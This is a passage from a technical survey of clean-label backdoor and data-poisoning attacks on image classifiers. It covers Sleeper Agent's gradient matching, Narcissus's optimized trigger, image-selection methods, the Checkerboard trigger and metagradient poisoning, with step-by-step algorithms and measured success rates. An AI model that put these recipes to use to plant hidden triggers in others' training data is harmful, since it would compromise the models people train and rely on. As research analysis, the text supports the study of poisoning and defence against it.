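The attack also weakened when the victim trained more of the network. Saha and colleagues made poisons with the features of the last convolutional layer and let the victim train either the final layer or all three fully connected layers from random weights. Accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% in the first case and 64.6% in the second. The attack lost part of its effect even though the convolutional layers stayed fixed, and those layers also change when the victim trains from scratch.

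### The objective and the algorithm

Sleeper Agent replaces the feature distance with the cosine objective of Witches' Brew:

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \cos\big(g_{\text{poison}},\; \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

Here $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the average training gradient of the $M$ poisons, each with its correct label, and $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is now the average over triggered source images. On CIFAR-10 the attack runs as follows:

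1. Train a surrogate on clean data for 40 epochs.
2. Compute the training gradient of every image in the adversarial class and keep the $M$ images with the longest gradients.
3. Give each of these images a random perturbation within $\varepsilon$.
4. Paste the trigger at random positions on source images, compute $\mathcal{A}$ with simulated augmentation, and update the poisons with signed Adam, keeping them within the bound.
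5. After 50, 100, 150 and 200 updates, retrain the surrogate on the whole training set with the current poisons in it, then carry on at the new weights.
6. Stop after 250 updates.

The trigger appears only in step 4, on images that the attacker never releases. The released poisons are cats with small changes spread over the picture. Without a bound on these changes, the optimizer might well reproduce the patch, since matching a gradient's direction can reconstruct the image that produced it. The bound of 16 units out of 255 is too small for a brightly coloured square at full strength. Someone who searches the training set for a repeated patch should therefore find none, and the attacker can keep the trigger secret until they use it.

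The attacker can also choose the trigger freely. The main experiments use one of Saha and colleagues' patches, 8 pixels square on CIFAR-10, which covers 6.25% of the image. When Souri and colleagues generated a new random patch for each of 24 runs, the average success rate was 82%, close to the 85% in the main experiment. The patch's size matters more than its pattern, as a patch 6 pixels square gave 65% even with the bound raised to 20.

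### Images with large gradients

Witches' Brew picks its base images at random from the adversarial class. Souri and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who posts images online can decide which ones to alter, and that images with larger gradients might make stronger poisons.

The last layer's gradient, $(q-e_y)\phi^\top$, shows what such images have in common. Its length is

$$\|q-e_y\|\cdot\|\phi\|.$$

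The first factor is close to zero when the model predicts the correct label with high confidence, and large when its confidence is low or its prediction is wrong. Selecting by gradient norm therefore favours images that are hard for the surrogate. The gradient of a poison built on an easy image may point in the right direction but be too small to move the parameters much, and the cosine objective does not correct this because it ignores gradient length. Selecting images with large gradients partly corrects it before the optimization begins. Larger gradients also help because each poison contributes to the summed gradient in proportion to the length of its own gradient, so perturbing an image with a tiny gradient barely changes the sum's direction.

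Later work found a similar effect in attacks that paste the trigger into the training images. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) ranked images by the length of the model's error, the factor $\|q-e_y\|$ above, and found that poisoning the harder ones gave higher success rates. Its explanation is that a model can learn an easy image from its ordinary features, whereas on a hard image the trigger is the more useful clue. That cannot fully explain the effect in Sleeper Agent, whose poisons contain no trigger, so hard images seem to help for more than one reason. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes two alternatives to gradient norm for finding hard images: the loss on each image, and the number of times during training that the model goes from classifying the image correctly to misclassifying it.

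### Retraining the surrogate on the poisons

Witches' Brew trains its surrogate only on clean data. The victim trains on the poisons, so its weights move away from the surrogate's, and the poisons may fit a model that no longer resembles the victim. MetaPoison deals with a related problem by using surrogates at many stages of training. Sleeper Agent instead updates its surrogate four times, each with a full round of training.

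Each round changes both gradients in the objective. The poisons' gradients change because the retrained surrogate has learned the current poisons. The surrogate may also already assign some triggered images to the adversarial class. Those images then have small gradients and contribute less to the average, so the next 50 updates concentrate on the triggered images that the surrogate still assigns to other classes.

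Four rounds of retraining seem to be enough. The success rate on CIFAR-10 was 63.5% with no retraining, 70.7% with two rounds, 85.3% with four and 86.5% with eight. The difference between four and eight rounds is much smaller than the standard errors of about 6 points.

Sleeper Agent retrains the surrogate on poisoned data, so the attacker needs the rest of the training set, or at least something similar, whereas Witches' Brew needs only the poisons and a trained network.

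*Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (2023) approaches the same mismatch without trying to predict where retraining will lead. It looks near the surrogate's weights $\theta^*$ for the point where the poisons work worst, and optimizes them for that point. In outline, the attacker minimizes

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*+v),$$

where $\rho$ limits the size of the search region. If the attack works even at the worst nearby weights, it should tolerate a victim that ends up somewhere else in the region. The method applies to both targeted and backdoor attacks, but the search covers only models with the surrogate's architecture.

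### What each addition contributes

Souri and colleagues tested the additions separately on CIFAR-10. They used ResNet-18 for both surrogate and victim, with a poison budget of 1% of the training set and $\varepsilon = 16$. The table gives success rates with their reported errors.

| Version of the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch fixed in the bottom-right corner | 19.25% (±3.01) |
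| Patch at random positions | 33.95% (±4.57) |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% (±5.78) |
| Random positions and selection | 63.49% (±6.13) |
| Random positions, retraining and selection | 85.27% (±5.90) |

Retraining and selection each add more than 20 points, and together they add nearly the sum of their separate gains. This suggests that they solve different problems, which is consistent with the reasoning behind them. Selection makes the poisons' gradients larger, and retraining keeps the direction of those gradients useful.

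The gain from random placement is harder to interpret. Varying the position could work like data augmentation and keep the poisons from fitting a single arrangement of dog and patch. But a randomly placed patch also covers the object more often than one in the corner. Saha and colleagues had kept their CIFAR-10 trigger in a corner because a random position might hide the object completely. Hiding the dog would remove evidence against "cat", though that alone would not make the model choose "cat".

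Souri and colleagues checked whether the poisons stay aligned while the victim trains by recording the cosine between the adversarial gradient and the poisons' gradient in every epoch. They compared a victim of the full attack, a victim of the attack without selection or retraining, and a clean model, for which they used clean images of the adversarial class. The full attack gave much better alignment than the other two. This is more direct evidence for the mechanism than the success rates are, because it comes from weights that the attacker never used. But it covers only the poisons' own gradient, whereas Geiping and colleagues measured alignment with whole training batches for Witches' Brew.

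With all the additions in place, the backdoor had little effect on clean images. Validation accuracy was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% for clean models, and accuracy on untriggered source images fell from 92.36% to 91.50%, a drop within the reported error. With the trigger present, the models assigned 85.27% of source images to the adversarial class, 12.96% to the correct class, and the rest to other classes. The attack also worked when surrogate and victim were both MobileNetV2 (73% success) or both VGG11 (75%). Using an ensemble of surrogates raised success further and helped when the victim's architecture was unknown.

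### Fewer poisons and smaller changes

The success rate rises quickly with the first few hundred poisons and then levels off:

| Poisons in CIFAR-10 | Share of the training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.71% (±4.10) |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.76% (±6.21) |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.48% (±5.24) |
| 400 | 0.8% | 81.44% (±5.25) |
| 500 | 1% | 85.27% (±5.90) |

With 50 poisons, the models classified 61% of triggered images correctly and assigned about 14% to classes other than the adversarial one. Counting every misclassification as a success would therefore raise the reported success rate from about 25% to 39%.

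The perturbation bound also has a large effect. With 500 poisons, the success rate was 37% at $\varepsilon = 8$, 56% at 10, 63% at 12, 78% at 14 and 85% at 16. Souri and colleagues tested the smaller bounds because earlier work had found that people can often spot poisoned images by eye. At $\varepsilon = 8$, where visual inspection is least likely to help, the attack still works on some images but fails on most.

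### Poisons from any class

Like MetaPoison, gradient matching does not need poisons from the adversarial class. Souri and colleagues chose the images with the largest gradients from all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and left every label correct. Their attack succeeded 42% of the time when they poisoned 1% of the training set, and 67% when they poisoned 3%.

The last layer may explain why these poisons are weaker. If the surrogate confidently assigns a triggered dog to its own class, the error that the attacker wants to imitate has a positive entry for "dog" and an equal negative entry for "cat". A cat that the model slightly mistakes for a dog produces an error with a cosine of 1 to this one. A ship that the model slightly mistakes for a dog has its negative entry at "ship", which limits the cosine to 0.5. For an image of a dog, the cosine is negative, because training on it strengthens the label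 "dog". Other layers can still contribute to the match, but the last layer makes it harder to achieve.

The adversarial-class images among these poisons may account for most of the attack's success. If selection took equal numbers from each class, a 1% budget would include 50 of them, and 50 such images alone gave a success rate of 25%, compared with the measured 42%. A 3% budget would include 150, for which the budget table suggests a rate between 50% and 72%, and the measured rate was 67%. These figures leave room for some contribution from the other classes, but clearly so only at the 1% budget. However, selection by gradient norm need not take equal numbers from each class, and Souri and colleagues did not test the other nine classes alone.

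### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues started from downloaded networks, retrained the surrogate twice and used a 30-by-30-pixel patch, which covers 1.8% of the image. With 0.05% of the training set poisoned and $\varepsilon = 16$, the attack succeeded 44% of the time on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2. Without retraining, the ResNet-18 rate was 22%. A random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so even the attack without retraining implants a real backdoor, although the attack fails on most triggered images with or without retraining.

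Under tighter limits, the attack succeeded less often but still worked 28% of the time at $\varepsilon = 8$, and 27% at $\varepsilon = 16$ with half the budget. At the full budget, a larger 45-pixel patch raised the rate to 50.5%, and a smaller 25-pixel patch lowered it to 38%.

The poisoned ImageNet models were less accurate than the clean ones, at 67.84% against 69.76% for ResNet-18 and 68.60% against 71.88% for MobileNetV2. The poisons may not be the cause, because the clean figures have no error bars and match the accuracies of the downloaded networks, whereas the poisoned models were trained from scratch with a different schedule.

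### Against earlier backdoors, and in other hands

Souri and colleagues compared Sleeper Agent with the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack and with the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, which makes an image harder to recognize before adding the trigger. They used the same randomly chosen class pairs for all three attacks, with a 1% budget, $\varepsilon = 16$ and victims trained from scratch. The average success rate over three architectures was 80.5% for Sleeper Agent, 4.1% for Hidden Trigger and 3.7% for the label-consistent attack.

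Neither competing method was designed for these conditions. Hidden Trigger is meant for a pretrained network that the attacker knows. The label-consistent attack normally puts a visible pattern in the training images, which Souri and colleagues had to make fainter to satisfy the bound. The comparison shows that the older methods fail when the victim trains from scratch and the changes must stay small, but it doesn't test them with a visible trigger.

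Souri and colleagues warn that the averages hide large differences between class pairs, and suggest that objects in some classes fill so much of the picture that they dominate it even with the patch in place. Some attacks change the class of nearly every triggered image and others of few, so an attacker who needs one particular pair can't rely on the average. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was above 95% in most trials but averaged only 85%, so the remaining trials must have done far worse. If the average covers 24 runs, as in the test with random patches, a standard error of 5.9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 29 points.

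Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, measured much lower rates, averaged over five runs on one class pair per dataset. The attack succeeded 0.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, but they allowed only 20 poisons and $\varepsilon = 10$, well below the smallest budget that Souri and colleagues had tried. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the rate was 0% with $\varepsilon = 16$ and 520 poisons, or 40% of the adversarial class, which is a more damaging result. They also appear to have limited the strength of the trigger at test time to the training bound, which would make Sleeper Agent's bold patch faint. On a dataset of faces, the rate was 36% with 20 poisons. The eight classes are combinations of make-up, smiling and an open mouth, and clean models reach only 79% accuracy, so ordinary mistakes may explain some of that rate.

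## Narcissus and other triggers optimized on a surrogate model

In Sleeper Agent, the attacker picks a trigger freely and then optimizes hundreds of images so that the victim learns to respond to it. *Narcissus*, an attack by Yi Zeng, Minzhou Pan and colleagues, instead optimizes the trigger and adds it to a few correctly labelled images that are otherwise unchanged. With 25 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it made victim models assign the attacker's chosen class to 97% of triggered test images from the other nine classes.

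### A surrogate built from one class

Zeng and colleagues consider a victim who gathers data from many sources, such as a company that trains a face recognition system on its users' photographs. A malicious user controls their own photographs but has nobody else's, and doesn't know who else is in the dataset. Sleeper Agent would be hard to use here because it needs images of the source class and a surrogate trained on all the classes. Narcissus needs only some examples of the adversarial class and some public images related to the task, such as faces from the web. In the experiments, the public images share no classes with the victim's dataset. For CIFAR-10, they come from Tiny-ImageNet.

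The attacker trains the surrogate on the public images until it converges, then fine-tunes it for a few epochs on examples of the adversarial class. Training on both sets at once works about as well, but the attacker would have to repeat all of the training for each new adversarial class instead of just the fine-tuning.

With 1,000 updates to the trigger, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85.88% without fine-tuning the surrogate, 97.36% after five epochs of fine-tuning and 83.80% after fifteen. Zeng and colleagues suggest that too much fine-tuning makes the surrogate's loss on the adversarial class so low that optimizing the trigger can reduce it little further. This is plausible, since a network trained on a single class can lower its loss by predicting that class for every image.

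### Optimizing the trigger

Let $D$ be the attacker's images of the adversarial class and $\theta_{\text{sur}}$ the surrogate's weights, which now stay fixed. The attacker looks for one pattern $p$ that lowers the surrogate's loss on all these images:

$$\min_{\|p\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{x \in D} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+p,\,\theta_{\text{sur}}),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big).$$

The label here is the correct one. If the adversarial class is "bird", the trigger is the pattern that makes the surrogate most confident that pictures of birds show birds. Zeng and colleagues describe it as pointing towards the inside of the class. The attack runs as follows:

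1. Start with $p = 0$.
2. Add $p$ to a batch of images from $D$, average the gradients of the loss with respect to $p$, and move $p$ a small step in the opposite direction.
3. Clip every entry of $p$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Add $p$ to a few randomly chosen images of the adversarial class, keep their labels and give them to the victim.
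6. At test time, multiply $p$ by 3 and add it to an image of any class.

Because step 6 amplifies the trigger, the perturbation bound covers only the training images. With $\varepsilon = 16$, the trigger can change a pixel of a test image by 48 units, or 19% of the range. Zeng and colleagues argue that test inputs get less scrutiny than training data because they often arrive online and need an answer in real time. Sleeper Agent relies on the same difference in scrutiny, since its patch appears at full strength at test time. But an attacker who can make only faint changes to the test input should expect lower success rates than Narcissus reports.

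### Why might a few images be enough?

A linear classifier shows how such a trigger could have a head start. Suppose the victim assigns an image $x$ to the adversarial class when the score $w\cdot x$ is positive. Adding the trigger with amplification $\kappa$ gives

$$w\cdot(x+\kappa p) = w\cdot x + \kappa\, w\cdot p .$$

If the attacker shifts every pixel value by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, $w\cdot p$ is zero on average, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. If the surrogate has the same weights as the victim, the optimized pattern is $p = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, and $w\cdot p$ equals $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, this is up to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times the standard deviation for a random pattern. The victim learns $w$ mainly from clean images, so the optimized pattern has this effect even without poisoning.

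But the same model also gives a reason for such a trigger to be learned slowly. One training step on a poisoned image, with learning rate $\alpha$, changes the response to the trigger by

$$\alpha\,\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot x + w\cdot p)\big)\,\big(x\cdot p + \|p\|^2\big).$$

The factor $1-\sigma$ is small when the classifier is confident of the label, and the optimized trigger makes it more confident. Before any poisoning, the optimized trigger therefore has a stronger effect than an unoptimized one, but each poison may add less to that effect.

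Two of the paper's results also fit poorly with the idea of a head start. Zeng and colleagues report a success rate of only 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model. If they measured this with their trigger in place, the trigger does almost nothing until the victim trains on the poisons. The attack also succeeded 85.88% of the time even without fine-tuning, when the surrogate had seen no labelled examples of the adversarial class. It is hard to see how that trigger could point towards the inside of the class. Zeng and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

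### Budgets and success rates

The main experiments used $\varepsilon = 16$ and ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch with augmentation. PubFig contains the faces of 83 celebrities, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset | Adversarial class | Poisons | Share of that class | Share of the training set | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bird | 25 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 97.36% |
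| PubFig | Miley Cyrus | 3 | about 2% if the class is of average size | 0.024% | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Bullfrog | 50 | 10% | 0.05% | 85.81% |

The Tiny-ImageNet budget is the same share of the whole dataset as the CIFAR-10 budget, but twenty times as large a share of the class. An attacker who supplies one class of Tiny-ImageNet would have to alter a tenth of its images.

Accuracy on clean images fell by less than half a percentage point on all three datasets. Each success rate averages three runs on a single adversarial class, so the table shows little about how much the rate varies between classes. Zeng and colleagues suggest that faces are an easy case because the images are large and resemble each other.

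With the same 25 poisons on CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent succeeded 6% of the time and the Hidden Trigger attack 4.87%. Both rates are for a trigger applied to one source class, which is easier than making it work on all nine non-target classes. However, 25 poisons is half the smallest budget that Souri and colleagues had tested, and their success rate at 50 was only 25%. The comparison shows that Narcissus works at budgets where the older attacks fail, but it doesn't cover the budgets those attacks were designed for.

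A separate experiment tested triggers that the attacker does not optimize, such as a simple patch, while varying the share of the adversarial class that was poisoned. These triggers exceeded a 90% success rate only when about 70% of the class was poisoned. That much poisoning lowered accuracy on clean images of the class from 94% to about 85%, which a victim could notice by comparing accuracy between classes. The Narcissus trigger almost always succeeded with 0.5% of the class poisoned, with little loss of accuracy.

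The attack succeeded much less often with a far smaller perturbation. With 25 poisons and $\varepsilon = 2$, its success rate was about 31%, with a reported error of 8 percentage points.

Zeng and colleagues also made a version of the trigger for physical scenes, where an attacker can't adjust every pixel. They restricted it to an 8-by-8-pixel square on 64-by-64 images and optimized it under random positions, rotations and hue shifts so that it would still work when captured by a camera. After they poisoned 50 bullfrog images, the model classified a scene as a bullfrog when a phone screen in it showed the square. Models poisoned with a white square or a square of random noise showed no such effect. They demonstrated this in a video but gave no success rate.

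### No model of the victim's training

MetaPoison, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent need the mixed second derivative $\nabla_\Delta\nabla_\theta R$ because they estimate how poisons will change the victim's parameters. The Narcissus objective contains no training step, so it needs only first derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. It also optimizes one pattern of 3,072 values instead of the 1.5 million values in 500 separate poisons. The attacker assumes that the victim will learn a pattern that repeatedly appears with the same label.

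This simplicity makes the trigger easier to discover. Every Narcissus poison contains the trigger at reduced strength, whereas a Sleeper Agent trigger never appears in the training data. Anyone who finds the original of one poisoned photograph can subtract it from the poisoned version to recover the pattern, except where pixel values were clipped. The pattern is also the same in every poison, so a detector can search for it.

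Narcissus randomly selects which images will carry the trigger, but other work suggests that this wastes part of the poisoning budget.

### Choosing the images that carry the trigger

Sleeper Agent selects images by gradient norm, which requires a surrogate trained on all the classes. *Wicked Oddities* looks for hard images when the attacker has only one class, using a network that somebody else has already trained. The attacker runs each image through the network and measures the distance to its 50 nearest neighbours within the class:

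$$s(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(1-\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x_i)\|}\right),$$

where $\phi$ gives the network's features and $x_1,\dots,x_{50}$ are the neighbours. The images with the highest scores become the poisons. These are the oddities of the title, images unlike most others in their class. On one class of CIFAR-10, the score had a correlation of 0.50 with a measure of difficulty that needs training data from all the classes.

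The main experiments tested this on three fixed triggers: a small patch, a second image blended faintly into the first, and a sinusoidal pattern called SIG. The table gives success rates against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons (10% of the class and 1% of the dataset). The network used for selection was trained on ImageNet labels.

| Trigger | Random images | Selected images |
|---|---|---|
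| Patch | 45.01% | 92.14% |
| Blended image | 37.55% | 60.86% |
| SIG | 60.54% | 85.42% |

With 250 poisons, selection raised the patch's success rate from 31% to 90%. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, patches had done as well only when most of the class was poisoned.

The gains were much smaller on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs that look little like the photographs in ImageNet. With 10% of the class poisoned, the best selection method raised the patch's success rate from 5.80% to only 10.91%. Another method, which trains a surrogate on the adversarial class and unrelated public images, sometimes did worse than random selection. For SIG against VGG19 on GTSRB, it lowered the success rate from 33.90% to 28.98%. The paper nevertheless describes the improvements on this dataset as consistent.

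*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* returns to a surrogate trained on all the classes and asks which other classes it confuses each image with. Let $n_m(x)$ be the number of times during training that the surrogate misclassifies image $x$ as class $m$, and $N_m$ the total for all images of the adversarial class. The score is

$$s(x) = \sum_m \left(1-\frac{f(N_m)}{\sum_k f(N_k)}\right) n_m(x),$$

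where $f$ is an increasing function such as $\log(1+N)$ or $N^2$. An unusual mistake counts for more than a common one. If the surrogate often takes birds for planes, an image that it takes for a frog gets a higher score for each such mistake.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a patch on randomly chosen images succeeded 37% of the time. The success rate rose to 53% when images were chosen by gradient norm, 72% when they were chosen by how often the surrogate misclassified them after getting them right, and 82% with the new score with a logarithm. Selection made a larger difference for a trigger that slightly reduces the number of colours in the blue channel, raising its success rate from 1.37% on random images to 82.54% with the best score.

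These best scores come from testing four choices of $f$, and the best choice differed between triggers. With $f(N)=N$, the patch reached only 69%, less than with forgetting counts alone. An attacker who can't test the options on a model like the victim's may therefore gain less. The paper links the choice of $f$ to how much of the image the trigger covers, which could help an attacker choose.

The attacker can also make the trigger less visible by choosing images that it blends into. Moving some of the trigger's strength from the green channel to the blue raises the success rate, and the change is hard to notice because human vision is less sensitive to blue.

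The fixed triggers in these experiments have no particular connection to the adversarial class, so the gains may not carry over to an optimized trigger. The Narcissus trigger makes the images it is added to easier to classify, yet the victim model learns the trigger from 25 such images.

### Checkerboard, a trigger without a surrogate

*Checkerboard*, by Yang and colleagues, questions whether a trigger needs to be optimized at all. Its trigger alternately raises and lowers pixels by $\varepsilon$ in a chessboard pattern across the image, with the same change in all three colour channels. The attacker can design it without a surrogate or any data, and uses images of the adversarial class only to add the trigger to them.

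The pattern comes from a question about statistics: which fixed shift makes a set of images easiest to separate from its unshifted copy? Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of natural images, $g$ a pattern with entries between $-1$ and 1, and $\varepsilon g$ the shift. Projecting the images onto a direction $w$ gives two distributions whose means differ by $\varepsilon\, w\cdot g$. Yang and colleagues measure separation by the squared difference between the means, divided by the sum of the variances, and take the best direction:

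$$\max_w \frac{(\varepsilon\, w\cdot g)^2}{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w} \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, g^\top \Sigma^{-1} g .$$

This is large when $g$ points in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so a pattern that flips between neighbours should stand out. To avoid estimating $\Sigma$ from data, Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a simple model of this smoothness. For a pattern shared by all colour channels, the attacker then maximizes

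$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2 + \beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the first sum covers all pairs of pixels that are next to each other horizontally or vertically, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants.

Each pair of neighbouring pixels contributes at most $4\lambda$, and each pixel contributes at most $\beta$. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere because its neighbouring pixels always have opposite signs. The checkerboard and its negative are the only solutions. In a 2 by 2 image, which has four neighbouring pairs, a checkerboard scores $16\lambda+4\beta$, stripes score $8\lambda+4\beta$, and a uniform shift scores $4\beta$.

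This proves that the checkerboard is the best pattern for the smoothness model, but not that a neural network will learn it. To test that, Yang and colleagues compared patterns on CIFAR-10, each with 20 poisons, $\varepsilon = 10$ and no amplification.

| Pattern | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.64% |
| Pattern from the measured covariance, colours free to differ | 10.23% |
| Pattern from the measured covariance, same in all colours | 93.48% |
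| Horizontal stripes | 58.44% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.01% |
| Checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks | 33.93% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.72% |

The results support the checkerboard more than they support the theory behind it. The pattern computed from the measured covariance, with each colour free to change independently, comes closest to solving the original separation problem, but it did poorly. It worked only after Yang and colleagues required the same change in every colour. They justify this requirement separately, noting that brightness is a more stable cue than colour. Under the smoothness model, horizontal and vertical stripes are equally good on square images, but their success rates differed by 26 percentage points.

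### How few poisons it needs

Yang and colleagues used a different budget for each dataset. CelebA-8 is the face dataset on which they also tested Sleeper Agent, and IN-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last two columns show success with the test-time trigger at training strength and at 1.5 times that strength.

| Dataset | Poisons | $\varepsilon$ | Share of class | Share of training set | Training strength | 1.5 times |
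|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10 | 0.4% | 0.04% | 95.72% | 99.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 96.39% | 99.48% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 10 | 0.04% | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 16 | 40% | 0.4% | 83.76% | 98.14% |

On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave a success rate of 74%. With 20 poisons for each of the ten adversarial classes, the average rate was 93%. A clean model assigned the adversarial class to at most 5.2% of images with the trigger, so the victim learns the response from the poisons. The 520 poisons used on IN-100 were a small share of the dataset but two-fifths of the adversarial class. With 460 poisons, the success rate fell from 84% to 59%.

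The regular pattern is also vulnerable to JPEG compression, which removes fine detail first. Compression at quality 85 or lower brought the success rate below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and IN-100. At quality 95, which is milder, the success rate was 45% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on IN-100. A pattern of 2-by-2 blocks survives compression better, but on CIFAR-10 Yang and colleagues raised the number of poisons from 20 to 100 for this version. At quality 85, its success rate was 48% with the trigger at training strength and 98% at double strength.

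The checkerboard has no connection to any class, so a trigger evidently doesn't have to point towards the adversarial class for a victim to learn it from a few images. Fine detail may also explain part of Narcissus's success. Its ordinary trigger contains strong high-frequency patterns. When Zeng and colleagues filtered these out to avoid detection, they reported a 90% success rate, but at a poison ratio of 0.8%, sixteen times the usual budget. They may not have needed a budget that large. Fine detail isn't enough by itself, since random noise has plenty of it and failed.

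### Is the comparison with optimized attacks fair?

Yang and colleagues compared Checkerboard with nine clean-label attacks, including Narcissus, Sleeper Agent, SIG and Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack. The others included GenBound, which derives its poisons from a theoretical bound on how well a backdoor generalizes, and COMBAT, which trains a generator to produce the trigger. Seven of the nine used the same perturbation bound and attacked all classes. With the trigger at training strength, the best of these seven reached a success rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, 11% on CIFAR-100, 48% on CelebA-8 and 58% on IN-100. Checkerboard beat all of them on every dataset.

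Some conditions favoured the optimized attacks, since those that needed a surrogate got one with the victim's architecture. But the budgets were far smaller than many of them were designed for. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10 and each attack's published settings, GenBound reached 93.1%, SIG 92.5% and COMBAT 92.2%, compared with 100% for Checkerboard at $\varepsilon = 16$. On IN-100, amplifying the triggers by 1.5 brought COMBAT to 85%. Checkerboard's advantage is clearest at very small budgets.

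Narcissus was also designed for very small budgets, which makes its poor results harder to explain. The table compares these results with two of the original CIFAR-10 experiments. The comparison relies on the assumption that Zeng and colleagues kept their usual threefold amplification at $\varepsilon = 2$.

| Narcissus experiment | Poisons | $\varepsilon$ in training | Strength at test time | Attack success rate |
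|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, main setting | 25 | 16 | 48 | 97.36% |
| Zeng and colleagues, small perturbation | 25 | 2 | 6 | about 31% |
| Yang and colleagues, amplified by 1.5 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 0.97% |

The lower bound and weaker amplification could explain a drop from the main setting, but not why the trigger did so much worse than one a fifth as strong in training and less than half as strong at test time. Five fewer poisons seem unlikely to explain the gap. Yang and colleagues attacked the plane class instead of birds and trained the victims for 100 epochs instead of 200, and either change could matter. But they also measured only 50.1% success for Narcissus with its published settings and 500 poisons, while the original paper reports near-perfect success with 25. Either their version of the attack is weaker than the original, or the original results depend on details that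 are hard to reproduce.

Success rates for other attacks vary between papers too. With 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, SIG reached 92.5% in Yang and colleagues' experiments but 60.54% on randomly chosen images in *Wicked Oddities*, possibly because the pattern's strength differed. Checkerboard's results show that a victim can learn a trigger from very few images even when the attacker hasn't optimized it. Checkerboard's margin over Narcissus is much less certain, and a fair test would have to reproduce the 97% result before changing the budget.

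## Metagradient descent, which differentiates through a whole training run

Unlike Checkerboard, which works without any model of the victim's training, metagradient descent calculates how each poison pixel affects the finished model through every training step. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used it to lower a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 1,000 of 40,000 training examples.

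This is not a clean-label result. The goal is lower accuracy overall, the attacker optimizes the labels as well as the images, and an image may move as far from its original as the valid pixel range allows. The method still matters for clean-label attacks because it computes exactly the hypergradient that MetaPoison and Witches' Brew approximate. ("Metagradient" is a broader term for the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to anything chosen before training, such as the data or the learning rate.)

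### Replaying the training run

Like back-gradient optimization, the method works backwards through the training steps and needs the parameters from each one. Standard automatic differentiation stores the intermediate results of every operation, which takes terabytes even for a small digit classifier. Storing only the state after each training step takes far less space, but still too much for a large model. Running gradient descent backwards avoids storing these states but causes problems with numerical precision.

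Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others when it needs them. This works only if the program can repeat the run exactly, so it fixes the order of the data, the augmentation and all other randomness. For a run of 4,096 steps, the algorithm could work as follows:

1. Train once and save 16 evenly spaced states, one every 256 steps.
2. Go to the last stretch of 256 steps, run it again from its saved start, and save a state every 16 steps.
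3. Go to the last 16 of those steps, run them again and save every state.
4. Backpropagate through these 16 steps, add their contribution to the hypergradient and delete their states.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the 16 steps before, and return to step 2 whenever a stretch of 256 is finished.

The program holds at most about 48 states at a time, and the calculation takes as much compute as four training runs, plus the backward pass. In general, splitting each stretch into $k$ parts requires about $k\log_k T$ stored states and $1+\log_k T$ runs for $T$ training steps. With $k=2$, the same example would need only 24 states but 13 runs. The result is the exact hypergradient of that particular run, apart from rounding.

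### Why ordinary training has to change

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to a standard training program, the hypergradients were often infinite and generally no help in optimization. A gradient describes only the effect of an infinitesimal change, but an attacker has to take finite steps. For example, the function $f(z) = z + 0.01\sin(1000z)$ rises by about 1 for every unit of $z$, but its slope is 11 at $z=0$ and $-9$ at $z = 0.00314$. Both slopes are exact, but neither is much use for predicting how the function changes over a larger step.

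Engstrom and colleagues call training *metasmooth* if its hypergradient changes slowly as the data change. To measure this, they choose a random direction in the space of training pixels and train three models: one on the original data, one on data moved a small distance $h$ in that direction, and one on data moved $2h$. Let $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$ be the resulting parameters. The score is

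$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_j d_j\,\text{sign}(\theta_h-\theta_0)_j\;\text{sign}(\theta_{2h}-\theta_h)_j}{\sum_j d_j}, \qquad d_j = \big|\theta_{2h}-\theta_0\big|_j .$$

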